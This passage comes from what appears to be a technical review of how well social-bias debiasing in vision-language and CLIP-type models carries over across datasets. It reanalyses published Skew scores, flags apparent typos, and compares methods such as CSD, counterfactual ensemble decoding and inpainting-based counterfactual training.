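The 72 comparisons aren't independent, because each pair of training runs supplies six of them, but CSD did better on at least five of the six scores in all 12 pairs. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that every pair would favour CSD would be about 1 in 4,000. This supports the claim that CSD, at the settings Cheng and colleagues chose, reduces Skew on CMSC more than plain fine-tuning does. But the advantage could come from emphasising certain images, from larger training steps, or from both.

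### Two printed values for one score

For Qwen-VL after plain fine-tuning on responsibility, Cheng and colleagues give the education MinSkew as −2.8545 in the main paper but −2.8045 in the supplement. Every other figure in the main paper's table matches the supplement, and the earlier version of the paper contains the same mismatch, so one of the two values is probably a typing error.

The untreated model scored −2.8242, which is between the scores in the supplement and the main paper. Responsibility training therefore slightly reduced bias on education if the supplement is right, but slightly increased it if the main paper is right. In the latter case, 4 of the 48 cross-subset scores got worse, rather than 3.

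Neither value is good evidence of transfer in either direction. If the model gives each of the seven education labels to 600 images, an even spread would put about 86 images of each race under each label. A Skew of −2.82 means that one race has only about 5. One more image of that race would raise the label's Skew by 0.18 and the average over the seven labels by about 0.026. That is more than the 0.020 improvement in the supplement, so one image could change whether bias appears to rise or fall.

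### One run each, and no error bars

Cheng and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell how much each score would vary between training runs of the same model. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training images, that depend on a number called the random seed. Researchers can repeat a run with different seeds to see how much the results vary.

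Variation between training runs can be much larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the seed. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the kind of collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

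Their comparison between groups of speakers was also unstable. The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual error bar for a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

If image models behave the same way, cross-subset scores, which are the ones that matter for transfer, will vary more between runs than intra-subset scores. The comparison is limited because Ginjala and colleagues used a learning rate at least 100 times as high as those of Cheng and colleagues, and smaller updates probably leave less room for chance. However, Ginjala and colleagues trained only small parts of the model, which usually calls for a higher rate.

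Bias in text models seems less sensitive to the seed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned language models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. The bias scores varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than scores for factual knowledge did. When they swapped the fine-tuning datasets between models, models that shared their original training had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Cognitive biases are not social biases, but Qwen-VL's social biases may also depend more on its original training than on its fine-tuning data, which would help explain why its education scores barely depended on which images it saw in plain fine-tuning.

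Repeating all 24 runs with five seeds each would take roughly 2,200 GPU hours, based on Cheng and colleagues' estimate of about 18 GPU hours per training session. Error bars for the choice of test images would take almost no compute, because they need no further training. *GGSS* (2026), a study of a method that debiases vision-language models while they answer, calculates them by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new random sample from the test items 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. It also resamples by the person's base identity. The equivalent for CMSC would be to resample whole scenes, keeping the seven racial versions of each scene together.

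Such error bars can change the conclusion. *GRADIEND* (2025) added them to results for existing methods of debiasing text models and found the methods less clearly effective than earlier research had suggested.

### The missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so even a precise estimate of the fall in bias would not show whether it came from the debiasing or from fine-tuning itself. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) separated these effects in three language models by also fine-tuning them on data that had not been debiased. It concluded that fine-tuning itself may account for a substantial part of the apparent reduction in bias.

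Qwen-VL's personality results raise the same suspicion. MinSkew went from −2.47 to −0.74 after training on either personality or responsibility images, and to −0.84 after training on education images. Since the three sets of images had nearly the same effect, the cause may be something they share. It could be the balance of race, gender and age, as Cheng and colleagues intended. It could also be practice at looking at a picture and choosing the right label, since using rare labels more often can by itself reduce Skew.

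A control experiment would help distinguish the two. A researcher could fine-tune Qwen-VL for the same number of steps on responsibility images that all show people of one race, gender and age. The model would train on the same task without seeing that a label applies equally to different groups. If bias on personality fell just as far, the balanced images would explain little of the reduction.

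## Transfer to other datasets in multimodal language models

Cheng and colleagues took models each trained on a single CMSC concept group and tested them on SocialCounterfactuals and FairFace. Bias usually fell, but it rose more often than it had on the other CMSC groups. The clearest failure was in Qwen-VL, which almost stopped giving some occupation labels to certain groups of real faces after training on personality or responsibility images. Training on all of CMSC avoided this failure. It also reduced bias on FairFace more than training on SocialCounterfactuals did, although CMSC's wider range of concepts may not be the reason.

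### Training on one concept group

Cheng and colleagues used FairFace's validation set of 10,954 face photographs and asked the models to choose among occupations taken from SocialCounterfactuals. Both tests are therefore about occupations, which are mostly new to a model trained on CMSC. The SocialCounterfactuals pictures usually show clothes and a setting, which FairFace's cropped faces mostly lack.

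Each cell below gives MinSkew, then MaxSkew. Bold marks a score further from zero than in the untreated model.

| Model and training group | SocialCounterfactuals, plain | SocialCounterfactuals, CSD | FairFace, plain | FairFace, CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, untreated | −2.06 / 0.40 | −2.06 / 0.40 | −2.88 / 0.65 | −2.88 / 0.65 |
| LLaVA-7B, personality | −1.99 / 0.39 | −1.92 / 0.37 | −1.19 / 0.58 | −1.17 / 0.57 |
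| LLaVA-7B, responsibility | −1.73 / **0.66** | −1.71 / **0.44** | −1.98 / **0.66** | −1.10 / 0.61 |
| LLaVA-7B, education | **−2.45** / **0.53** | **−2.38** / **0.53** | −1.42 / 0.62 | −0.99 / 0.60 |
| LLaVA-13B, untreated | −2.57 / 0.38 | −2.57 / 0.38 | −3.36 / 0.59 | −3.36 / 0.59 |
| LLaVA-13B, personality | −2.54 / 0.34 | −2.34 / 0.33 | −3.32 / 0.58 | −2.62 / **0.59** |
| LLaVA-13B, responsibility | −2.53 / 0.29 | −2.43 / 0.27 | −1.39 / 0.59 | −1.35 / 0.57 |
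| LLaVA-13B, education | −2.24 / 0.29 | −2.21 / 0.29 | **−3.43** / 0.57 | −3.29 / 0.55 |
| Qwen-VL, untreated | −0.61 / 0.60 | −0.61 / 0.60 | −1.63 / 0.85 | −1.63 / 0.85 |
| Qwen-VL, personality | −0.57 / 0.42 | −0.57 / 0.41 | **−3.16** / 0.70 | **−3.10** / 0.70 |
| Qwen-VL, responsibility | −0.55 / 0.39 | −0.51 / 0.35 | **−3.47** / 0.66 | **−3.01** / 0.62 |
| Qwen-VL, education | −0.59 / 0.41 | −0.56 / 0.39 | **−1.68** / 0.65 | −1.35 / 0.63 |
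| Bunny, untreated | −0.43 / 0.61 | −0.43 / 0.61 | −1.14 / 0.53 | −1.14 / 0.53 |
| Bunny, personality | −0.42 / **0.61** | −0.42 / 0.60 | −1.13 / 0.53 | −1.13 / 0.53 |
| Bunny, responsibility | −0.42 / 0.60 | −0.42 / 0.59 | −1.13 / 0.53 | −1.12 / 0.53 |
| Bunny, education | −0.42 / 0.59 | −0.41 / 0.56 | **−1.22** / 0.52 | −1.09 / 0.47 |

Plain fine-tuning made 10 of the 48 scores worse, compared with 3 of 48 in the cross-subset tests. Five of those 10 changes are smaller than 0.1 and could easily be chance. CSD, which gives extra weight to groups the model neglects, made 6 of 48 worse, compared with none in the cross-subset tests. CSD scored better than plain fine-tuning in 47 of the 48 comparisons, so its advantage on CMSC carried over to the other two datasets.

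Both scores got worse in only one case. Training LLaVA-7B on education images, with either method, increased its bias on SocialCounterfactuals. Under plain fine-tuning, the most neglected group went from about 13% of its proper share of an occupation label to 9%, and the most favoured group from 1.5 times its share to 1.7 times. The same training had reduced the model's bias on held-out education images, so the intra-subset test did not reveal this increase.

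FairFace MinSkew varied far more than any other score. Of the 12 models with plain fine-tuning, four improved by 0.9 or more, six moved by less than 0.1, and two got worse by at least 1.5. Responsibility training produced both the largest improvement, in LLaVA-13B, and the largest deterioration, in Qwen-VL, so testing one of these models would not have shown how the other would respond.

### Qwen-VL on FairFace

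Plain fine-tuning worsened Qwen-VL's MinSkew on FairFace from −1.63 to −3.16 with personality images, and to −3.47 with responsibility images. The most neglected group typically received 20% of its proper share of a label before training, and 4% or 3% afterwards. MaxSkew improved from 0.85 to 0.70 and 0.66, so the most favoured group went from 2.3 times to about twice its proper share.

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain this. CSD on the same two sets of images gave −3.10 and −3.01, so all four runs gave nearly the same result. New concepts can't fully explain it either, because the same models improved on both scores when the occupations appeared in SocialCounterfactuals pictures.

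The two scores can move in opposite directions because they describe different groups. Suppose a model labels 700 faces "nurse", when an even spread would include 100 of each race. Before training, the 700 include 233 faces of the most favoured race, 20 of the most neglected, and 447 of the other five combined. After training, they include 193, 3 and 504. MaxSkew has improved from 0.85 to 0.66, and MinSkew has worsened from −1.61 to −3.51, close to the changes in Qwen-VL. The labels are more evenly spread in the sense that fewer of the 700 faces would need to change to make the groups equal, but the model has almost stopped applying the label to one race.

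The same scores could also reflect a worse bias. Suppose 686 of the 700 faces are women and 14 are men, and no race is far above its share. MaxSkew is then ln(0.98 / 0.5) = 0.67 and MinSkew is ln(0.02 / 0.5) = −3.22. These values are also close to Qwen-VL's, but here the model assigns the occupation almost entirely by gender. MaxSkew looks moderate only because the skew of a group that makes up half the test set can't exceed 0.69.

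Cheng and colleagues don't report which groups produced the extreme values or how many occupations they used, so the averages could reflect a change in most occupations or a collapse in a few. Separate scores for race, gender and age would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until someone publishes them, a developer should treat the result as a failure to transfer, even though it would count as a success on MaxSkew alone.

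### Training on all of CMSC

The results are much better when Cheng and colleagues train on all 18 concepts together.

| Model and test | Untreated | Plain | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, SocialCounterfactuals | −2.06 / 0.40 | −0.47 / 0.36 | −0.35 / 0.31 |
| LLaVA-7B, FairFace | −2.88 / 0.65 | −1.02 / 0.49 | −0.86 / 0.40 |
| LLaVA-13B, SocialCounterfactuals | −2.57 / 0.38 | −0.47 / **0.41** | −0.31 / 0.37 |
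| LLaVA-13B, FairFace | −3.36 / 0.59 | −1.31 / 0.41 | −0.71 / 0.38 |
| Qwen-VL, SocialCounterfactuals | −0.61 / 0.60 | −0.28 / 0.40 | −0.24 / 0.29 |
| Qwen-VL, FairFace | −1.63 / 0.85 | −1.39 / 0.69 | −0.77 / 0.26 |
| Bunny, SocialCounterfactuals | −0.43 / 0.61 | −0.42 / 0.59 | −0.40 / 0.55 |
| Bunny, FairFace | −1.14 / 0.53 | −1.00 / 0.42 | −0.90 / 0.26 |

Only one of the 16 scores got worse with plain fine-tuning, and none did with CSD. Qwen-VL's FairFace MinSkew improved to −1.39 with plain fine-tuning and −0.77 with CSD, so the most underrepresented group went from 20% of its proper share to 25% and 46%, respectively. The full set contains the same kinds of personality and responsibility images that did so much harm on their own, but training on them together with the education images somehow prevented that harm.

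Training on all three groups together also improved MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals by more than the sum of the separate changes. In LLaVA-7B, plain fine-tuning on personality and responsibility images improved it by 0.07 and 0.33, and education images worsened it by 0.40. These changes sum to zero, but training on all three groups improved it by 1.58. For LLaVA-13B, the separate changes sum to a gain of 0.42, and the combined gain is 2.10.

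One explanation is that a model may be more likely to learn a general rule from 18 varied concepts than from a single group of them. The other is that the models probably took more training steps on the full training set, which is about three times as large as an average concept group. LLaVA-7B might have needed more training before its answers about occupations changed, whatever the images showed.

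These results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could test this by training one model on 16,000 images from a single concept group and another on 16,000 images spread over all 18 concepts, both for the same number of steps. If breadth matters, the second model should show less bias on the other datasets.

### Transfer between CMSC and SocialCounterfactuals

Cheng and colleagues also trained all four models on SocialCounterfactuals and tested them on CMSC, so we can compare transfer in both directions. The table shows scores before and after plain fine-tuning, with MinSkew first.

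| Model | Trained on CMSC, tested on SocialCounterfactuals | Trained on SocialCounterfactuals, tested on CMSC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.06 → −0.47; 0.40 → 0.36 | −1.62 → −1.60; 1.48 → 0.81 |
| LLaVA-13B | −2.57 → −0.47; 0.38 → 0.41 | −1.67 → −1.72; 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen-VL | −0.61 → −0.28; 0.60 → 0.40 | −1.51 → −1.36; 1.10 → 1.03 |
| Bunny | −0.43 → −0.42; 0.61 → 0.59 | −1.58 → −1.53; 1.42 → 1.18 |

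In LLaVA-7B, debiasing transferred better from CMSC to SocialCounterfactuals than in the other direction, as measured by MinSkew. Training on CMSC raised the most underrepresented group's share of an occupation label on SocialCounterfactuals from 13% to 62% of its proper level. Training on SocialCounterfactuals left the corresponding figure on CMSC at 20%. Training on CMSC itself improved the MinSkew score on that dataset to −0.71, so the model's answers there were not unusually hard to change.

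The comparison is less informative for LLaVA-13B. Its MinSkew on CMSC reached only −1.51 even after plain fine-tuning on CMSC, so training on SocialCounterfactuals was unlikely to improve it. In Bunny, neither direction of transfer had much effect on MinSkew.

SocialCounterfactuals training did, however, cut LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew on CMSC from 1.48 to 0.81, the same value that CMSC training achieved. In LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL, too, the two training sets gave MaxSkews on CMSC within 0.04 of each other. Training on occupations alone therefore reduced the overrepresentation of favoured groups on other concepts, though it did much less for underrepresented groups.

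CSD narrows the gap for Qwen-VL. When Cheng and colleagues trained it on SocialCounterfactuals with CSD, its MinSkew on CMSC went from −1.51 to −0.71, close to the −0.62 it reached when trained on CMSC with CSD. The LLaVA models still ended at about −1.5. Whether bias reduction carries over only from CMSC to SocialCounterfactuals, and not the other way, therefore depends on the model, the training method and the score.

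### Which dataset is better for training

FairFace allows a fairer comparison because neither training set includes its photographs. The table gives FairFace MinSkew.

| Model | Untreated | SocialCounterfactuals, plain | CMSC, plain | SocialCounterfactuals, CSD | CMSC, CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.78 | −1.02 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −1.79 | −1.31 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
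| Qwen-VL | −1.63 | −1.82 | −1.39 | −0.92 | −0.77 |
| Bunny | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.00 | −1.07 | −0.90 |

With plain fine-tuning, CMSC gave better MinSkew and MaxSkew than SocialCounterfactuals in all four models. With CSD, it was better on seven of the eight scores and tied on the other. Plain fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals also made Qwen-VL's FairFace MinSkew slightly worse, so Qwen-VL's problem with FairFace isn't specific to CMSC.

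Cheng and colleagues credit this result to CMSC's greater variety of concepts. Two facts support this explanation. SocialCounterfactuals provides about 137,000 training images, almost three times as many as CMSC, so CMSC's better result didn't come from having more images. The models trained on SocialCounterfactuals also should have had an advantage on FairFace, because the test uses occupations from SocialCounterfactuals.

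But the two datasets differ in more than their concepts. CMSC uses the same seven race groups as FairFace and labels every image by age, while SocialCounterfactuals has six race groups and covers age in only two of its three segments. CMSC also comes from a newer image generator. Any of these differences could give CMSC an advantage on a test that covers race, gender and age in real photographs.

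The images in each concept group have the same race groups, age labels and generator as the full CMSC set. With plain fine-tuning, though, only four of the 12 models trained on a single group had a better FairFace MinSkew than the same model trained on SocialCounterfactuals. Those features alone are therefore not enough to make CMSC the better training set. This result fits the claim about breadth, but each group is also much smaller than SocialCounterfactuals, so size could explain it too.

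### The 64% and 30% figures

In their introduction, Cheng and colleagues write that CMSC gives LLaVA-7B a "64% debiasing effect", compared with 30% for SocialCounterfactuals. They don't name the test or the score behind these percentages. The best match is FairFace MinSkew under plain fine-tuning:

- **CMSC:** from −2.88 to −1.02, a reduction of 65% (64.6% before rounding).
- **SocialCounterfactuals:** from −2.88 to −1.78, a reduction of 38%.

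The first figure is correct if they dropped the decimals, but the second is eight points too low. CMSC's advantage on this score is 26 percentage points, not 34. On FairFace MaxSkew, the reductions are only 25% and 17%.

Before training, the most neglected group typically received 6% of the labels it should have had. This rose to 17% after training on SocialCounterfactuals and 36% after training on CMSC. CMSC was substantially better, but it still left the group well short of its proper share.

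With CSD, LLaVA-7B's FairFace MinSkew is −0.8622 after training on either dataset, a reduction of 70%. An exact match to four decimal places is unlikely, so one of the two values may be a copying error. The CMSC value is more doubtful, because the earlier version of the paper gives −0.8622 for the model trained on SocialCounterfactuals.

Qwen-VL's scores on all three general benchmarks are also identical whether it was trained on CMSC or SocialCounterfactuals, both with plain fine-tuning and with CSD. At least some of these figures were probably copied. This doesn't affect the bias comparisons, but it weakens the evidence that Qwen-VL kept its general ability under both kinds of training.

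### Newer training methods

Two newer studies reduce bias by training, but their main results come from the benchmarks they trained on. *FairReason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods: fine-tuning on correct answers, training on a stronger model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. The models were trained on about 3,000 questions from VLBiasBench, a benchmark of social bias in pictures, and tested on other questions from it. Reinforcement learning worked best, raising Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.35 to 0.54 and InternVL3's from 0.38 to 0.54, but the test can't show whether either model would be less biased on another dataset.

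In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find small adjustments to a model's internal activations, leaving the original model unchanged. Their main experiment took both the training and the test images from SocialCounterfactuals. They showed a model a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. If both had it, an unbiased model should pick each about equally often. If only one did, there was a right answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately.

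Measuring accuracy separately matters because the adjustments can lower it along with bias. At full strength, they reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's bias from 25.8% to 8.7%, but its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. At one-fifth strength, bias fell to 15.4% and accuracy only to 95.7%. Cheng and colleagues did not include a similar check in their cross-dataset tests, so it is unclear whether their models still recognised the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals.

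### Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding

Some of the researchers who built GenderBias-VL have since tried a method that doesn't train on social concepts at all. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, correct each answer as the model writes it. Their method, CED, learns what distinguishes groups in one set of photographs and applies this to others:

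1. **Find a direction for each group difference.** The researchers take 1,000 images per group from three collections of photographs: FairFace, PATA and Phase. At each layer of the model's vision part, they train a simple classifier to tell, for example, men from women. Its weights form a direction, d, in the model's internal representation of the image.
2. **Create a counterfactual representation.** When a new picture arrives, the method shifts its representation, h, away from the person's perceived group: h′ = h − α × P × σ × d. Here P is the classifier's estimate of the group, σ adjusts for the typical spread of values at that layer, and α sets the strength. The method never generates a second picture.
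3. **Combine the answers.** The language part processes both versions. The method finds the layer where their predictions for the next token differ most, combines the two sets of scores there, and picks the next token from the result.

Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 90% for a picture of a woman and 60% for a picture of a man in the same scene. If the shift works perfectly, each picture is the other's counterfactual, so the method combines the same two predictions for both and the answer no longer depends on gender. The same applies if the question is about good students instead of nurses. A developer doesn't need to know in advance which concepts will come up, but the directions have to work on new kinds of images.

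The weights for combining the scores depend on −p ln p for each token, where p is its probability. This quantity never exceeds 0.37, so at the default setting each weight lies between 0.41 and 0.59, and the method is close to a plain average. This helps explain why the bias score stayed between 7.86% and 7.99% across a sixteenfold change in the setting that controls the weights.

Xiao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 on three benchmarks. On the ten most biased occupation pairs in GenderBias-VL, the results were:

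| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.24% | 7.90% | 68.53% | 68.89% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.70% | 4.10% | 77.65% | 75.99% |
| InternVL2 | 16.21% | 9.12% | 76.10% | 78.82% |

Bias fell by 61% on average, with little change in accuracy. The other two benchmarks, ModSCAN and VisBias, use real photographs. On ModSCAN, where models choose which of several faces fits an occupation, description or personality trait, racial bias fell by 48% on average. On VisBias, where models write free descriptions of people in seven occupations, the gender difference in stereotyped words fell by 38%, and the difference in positive tone fell by 66%.

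This is better evidence of broad transfer than any single result from Cheng and colleagues, because the same approach worked on synthetic and real pictures, on gender and race, and on both fixed choices and free text. But the researchers chose α separately for each model and benchmark, using 10% of the test data, so this isn't a pure cross-dataset test.

That help seems to have been modest, at least for LLaVA-1.5 on GenderBias-VL. With any α from 1 to 9, bias stayed at about 10.7% or below, less than half its original level. Xiao and colleagues don't report the same check on the other benchmarks.

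Learning a gender direction from other photographs is not enough by itself to reduce bias much. A simpler method used the same images but removed the gender direction from the representation instead of averaging over both versions. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's bias only from 23.24% to 22.38% and had even less effect on the other two models.

CED needs access to the model's internal workings and took 42% longer than the original LLaVA-1.5 to write an answer. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare it with fine-tuning. They also used different benchmarks and scores from Cheng and colleagues, and mostly different models, so it isn't possible to say which approach transfers better.

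### Training on real faces and testing on synthetic scenes

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* tests transfer from real faces to synthetic pictures, the reverse of the direction Cheng and colleagues tested. Its method, DebiasLens, trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the image features as a longer list with only a few active entries. The researchers look for entries that respond to a particular social group, switch them off, and convert the list back into image features.

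They applied this to InternVL2-8B and tested it on SBBench, a benchmark of questions about synthetic pictures of people. When they used FairFace to train the autoencoder and find the entries for age, accuracy on the age questions rose from 43.1% to 48.5%. When they used synthetic pictures adapted from SBBench itself, accuracy reached only 45.3%.

Training on data from another source therefore worked better than training on data similar to the test data. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because they had only a few hundred suitable synthetic pictures, compared with tens of thousands of FairFace photographs. Real photographs aren't necessarily better for training, then, but the result shows that a correction learned from cropped real faces can still help on synthetic pictures that include a background.

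At full strength, DebiasLens lowered InternVL2-8B's score on a general reasoning test from 537 to 401. With a mix of 60% corrected and 40% original features, the score fell only to 478, and accuracy on the age questions was still 47.5%.

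## Transfer in CLIP-type models: unseen occupations and real photographs

Training contrastive models such as CLIP on counterfactual images reduced their bias on occupations left out of training and on real photographs that show a person's clothes and surroundings, although CLIP became worse at recognising ordinary objects. A method that trained on real faces and counterfactual captions worked nearly as well on a second collection of faces as on the first. It had little measured effect on full-body photographs, possibly because of how the researchers calculated the score.

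### How contrastive fine-tuning works

A contrastive model trains on batches of matched images and captions. The training program computes the similarity, S, between every caption and every image in the batch. It then turns each caption's similarities into probabilities:

P(image k | caption j) = exp(S_jk / τ) / Σ_m exp(S_jm / τ)

The loss is −ln P for the correct image. The program also computes the loss from images to captions and averages the results. The temperature, τ, which is about 0.01 in CLIP, sets how much small differences in similarity matter. If the caption "a nurse preparing medication" has a similarity of 0.28 with a picture of a woman and 0.25 with the matching picture of a man, the woman's picture gets about 20 (e³) times the probability of the man's.

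If both pictures have that caption, their summed loss, −ln P(woman) − ln P(man), is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. Training therefore moves the man's picture closer to the caption until gender no longer affects the match.

The captions in SocialCounterfactuals name the person's race and gender, so a model trained on them has to tell the 12 versions of a scene apart. This could still reduce bias, because words such as "Asian" and "female" account for the differences between the pictures, so "doctor" can come to represent only what the pictures share.

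### Occupations left out of training

Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA separately on each of the three segments of SocialCounterfactuals. The table shows average MaxSkew on the held-out 20% of occupations before and after training.

| Attributes that vary | CLIP | ALIP | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 1.40 → 1.16 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 1.28 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
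| Physical characteristics and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.55 → 1.13 | 1.12 → 0.97 |

MaxSkew fell in all nine models. For CLIP on race and gender, the most common of the 12 groups typically filled 2.8 of the top 12 places before training and 2.2 afterwards. An even result would give each group one place. CLIP and ALIP improved most on physical characteristics and race, although that segment has the fewest images.

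Howard and colleagues conclude that the effect extends to subjects the models did not see in training, and suggest that it may extend beyond the occupations they studied. The results support the first claim, although some test occupations may be near-synonyms or lookalikes of training ones. They provide little evidence about the second. A model that has learned to ignore gender when searching for plumbers may also do so for electricians, but personality and education are less closely related to the training occupations. Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind of transfer by testing across concept groups.

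The search test avoids two problems with Cheng and colleagues' questions. Its query doesn't mention race, gender or age, and labelling more pictures correctly can't lower its score.

### From synthetic pictures to real photographs

Howard and colleagues tested the CLIP model they had trained on race and gender with two collections of real photographs. Its MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA. They report reductions of 15% and 12%, but the VisoGender figures give a reduction of 19%.

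Both percentages make the change sound larger than it is. VisoGender has equal numbers of men and women, so a MaxSkew of 0.269 before training means the more common gender typically made up 65% of the top results. After training, it made up 62%. With only 690 photographs and no error bars, some of this drop could be chance.

The result still matters because the debiasing carried over from synthetic images to real ones. Chen and colleagues warn that synthetic counterfactual sets may contain artefacts specific to the image generator. If CLIP had learned to ignore race and gender only in images that look like Stable Diffusion output, its scores on real photographs should not have improved.

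The training also reduced CLIP's accuracy on four general image-recognition tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.25% | 55.38% |
| Caltech256 | 83.43% | 79.72% |
| CIFAR100 | 64.17% | 61.46% |
| CIFAR10 | 88.80% | 86.72% |

This degradation amounts to nearly 10% more mistakes on ImageNet, and it is much larger than the changes Cheng and colleagues found in multimodal language models. Howard and colleagues nevertheless call it minimal. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked the right caption first for 69.2% of images, up from 67.1%, but the right image first for 67.3% of captions, down from 69.4%. Howard and colleagues did not tune the training to protect general ability, and they suggest that mixing in real images might help.

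### Repainting the person and keeping the scene

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They’re All Doctors*, made counterfactual images by repainting only the visible parts of the body. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Write captions.** A language model writes about 8,300 captions for roughly 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup." The researchers remove any words about race or gender.
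2. **Generate base images.** An image generator draws three pictures for each caption. Extra instructions vary the person's nationality, age, gender, skin colour, body type and hair.
3. **Mark the body.** Another model finds the hair, face, arms and legs in each picture. It leaves clothes unmarked.
4. **Repaint.** A generator fills the marked areas with four different people, a technique called inpainting.

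This gives about 100,000 images of professions, and Abdel Magid and colleagues made a similar number for other concepts. Inpainting preserves the background and clothes more directly than Prompt-to-Prompt, which only steers the generator toward reusing a layout. But the new person has the same clothes and pose as the old one, and the researchers acknowledge that both can be clues to a person's group.

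During training, several versions of a scene share one neutral caption. The researchers also add a second loss, which pulls versions of the same base image towards each other. For two such images with representations z_i and z_j, it is

−ln [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(z_i · z_k / τ)]

After training, they take a weighted average of the fine-tuned model's parameters and those of the original CLIP. The weight α ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model), and the main results use 0.5.

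Abdel Magid and colleagues tested two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, on FairFace and PATA, after removing images of people under 19 and rebalancing both datasets by race and gender. ViT-B/16 divides each image into smaller patches and is generally more accurate. The table shows MaxSkew before and after debiasing.

| Test set and model | Race | Gender | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
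| FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.41 |
| PATA, ViT-B/32 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.70 |
| PATA, ViT-B/16 | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.63 |

The paper's summary gives improvements of 40% to 66% across its bias measures. The ViT-B/16 results on FairFace fit that range, but on PATA, MaxSkew fell by 0% to 28%.

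The FairFace results are convincing because each score covers the top 1,000 photographs, so chance has little effect. The PATA results are harder to interpret. In at least one PATA experiment, the researchers counted only the top 24 photographs, and that experiment's scores match those in the table. If a model picked 24 photographs at random from a balanced collection, its MaxSkew would average about 0.42 for race, 0.14 for gender and 0.7 for the ten combined groups. Most of the scores after training are at or below those levels, and the original CLIP's were not far above them, so the test can't show whether much bias remains.

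On PATA, the fine-tuned model also retrieved more of the correct photographs for all ten combinations of race and gender, by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the gap between the groups with the best and worst results narrowed from 8 points to 6. So the model did not become more even by matching people to captions at random.

ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 61% for ViT-B/16 and from 63% to 55% for ViT-B/32, about twice the loss that Howard and colleagues found. A smaller α reduces this loss. With α up to 0.2, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly and bias still fell, though less than with α at 0.5.

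The second loss probably doesn't contribute much. On PATA, MaxSkew for race was 0.41 when training used the ordinary loss alone and 0.39 when both losses had equal weight. The amount of data had a clearer effect. Increasing the number of profession images from 25,000 to 100,000 lowered MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.30 to 0.25 for race and from 0.17 to 0.13 for gender.

### Over-debiasing and the ABLE score

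*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* uses the term *over-debiasing* for the loss of matching ability it reports in earlier debiasing methods. One of these, CLIP-clip, deletes the entries in CLIP's representations that reveal the most about a person's group. Another, Biased-prompts, needs no training. It compares prompts such as "male" and "female" to find a direction in the text representation, then removes that direction.

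With ViT-B/32, CLIP-clip lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace only from 0.138 to 0.107, yet ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.6%. The researchers attribute this to unequal treatment of images and text. Biased-prompts changes only the text, while CLIP-clip deletes the same entries from images and text, which assumes that the bias is in the same place in both. The researchers' association tests suggest that it is not, because CLIP's image encoder linked men with careers and women with family, whereas its text encoder had no significant link of that kind but did have biases involving race and science.

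Their own method leaves CLIP frozen and trains a small network, B, to estimate the part of each representation that carries group information. It then subtracts that part:

debiased representation = original − B(original)

Two losses train the network. The *bias alignment* loss makes the part removed from an image correspond to the part removed from its caption. Each removed part is compared with many recent examples of its own kind, image or text, and training brings the two patterns of similarity into agreement. The loss doesn't require the parts themselves to be identical, because that could erase useful detail.

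The *counterfactual text* loss uses pairs of captions such as "This is a photo of a middle-aged white male" and the same sentence ending in "female". The program picks one caption at random and debiases it. The debiased caption must match a set of images in the same way as the original caption. Because either caption may have to replace the other, the network learns to remove what distinguishes them.

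The images are real faces from FairFace or UTKFace, another collection of face photographs. The researchers decided against counterfactual images because generating them took too much computing and the results were unreliable. Their experiments therefore test how far debiasing transfers after training on counterfactual captions rather than counterfactual images.

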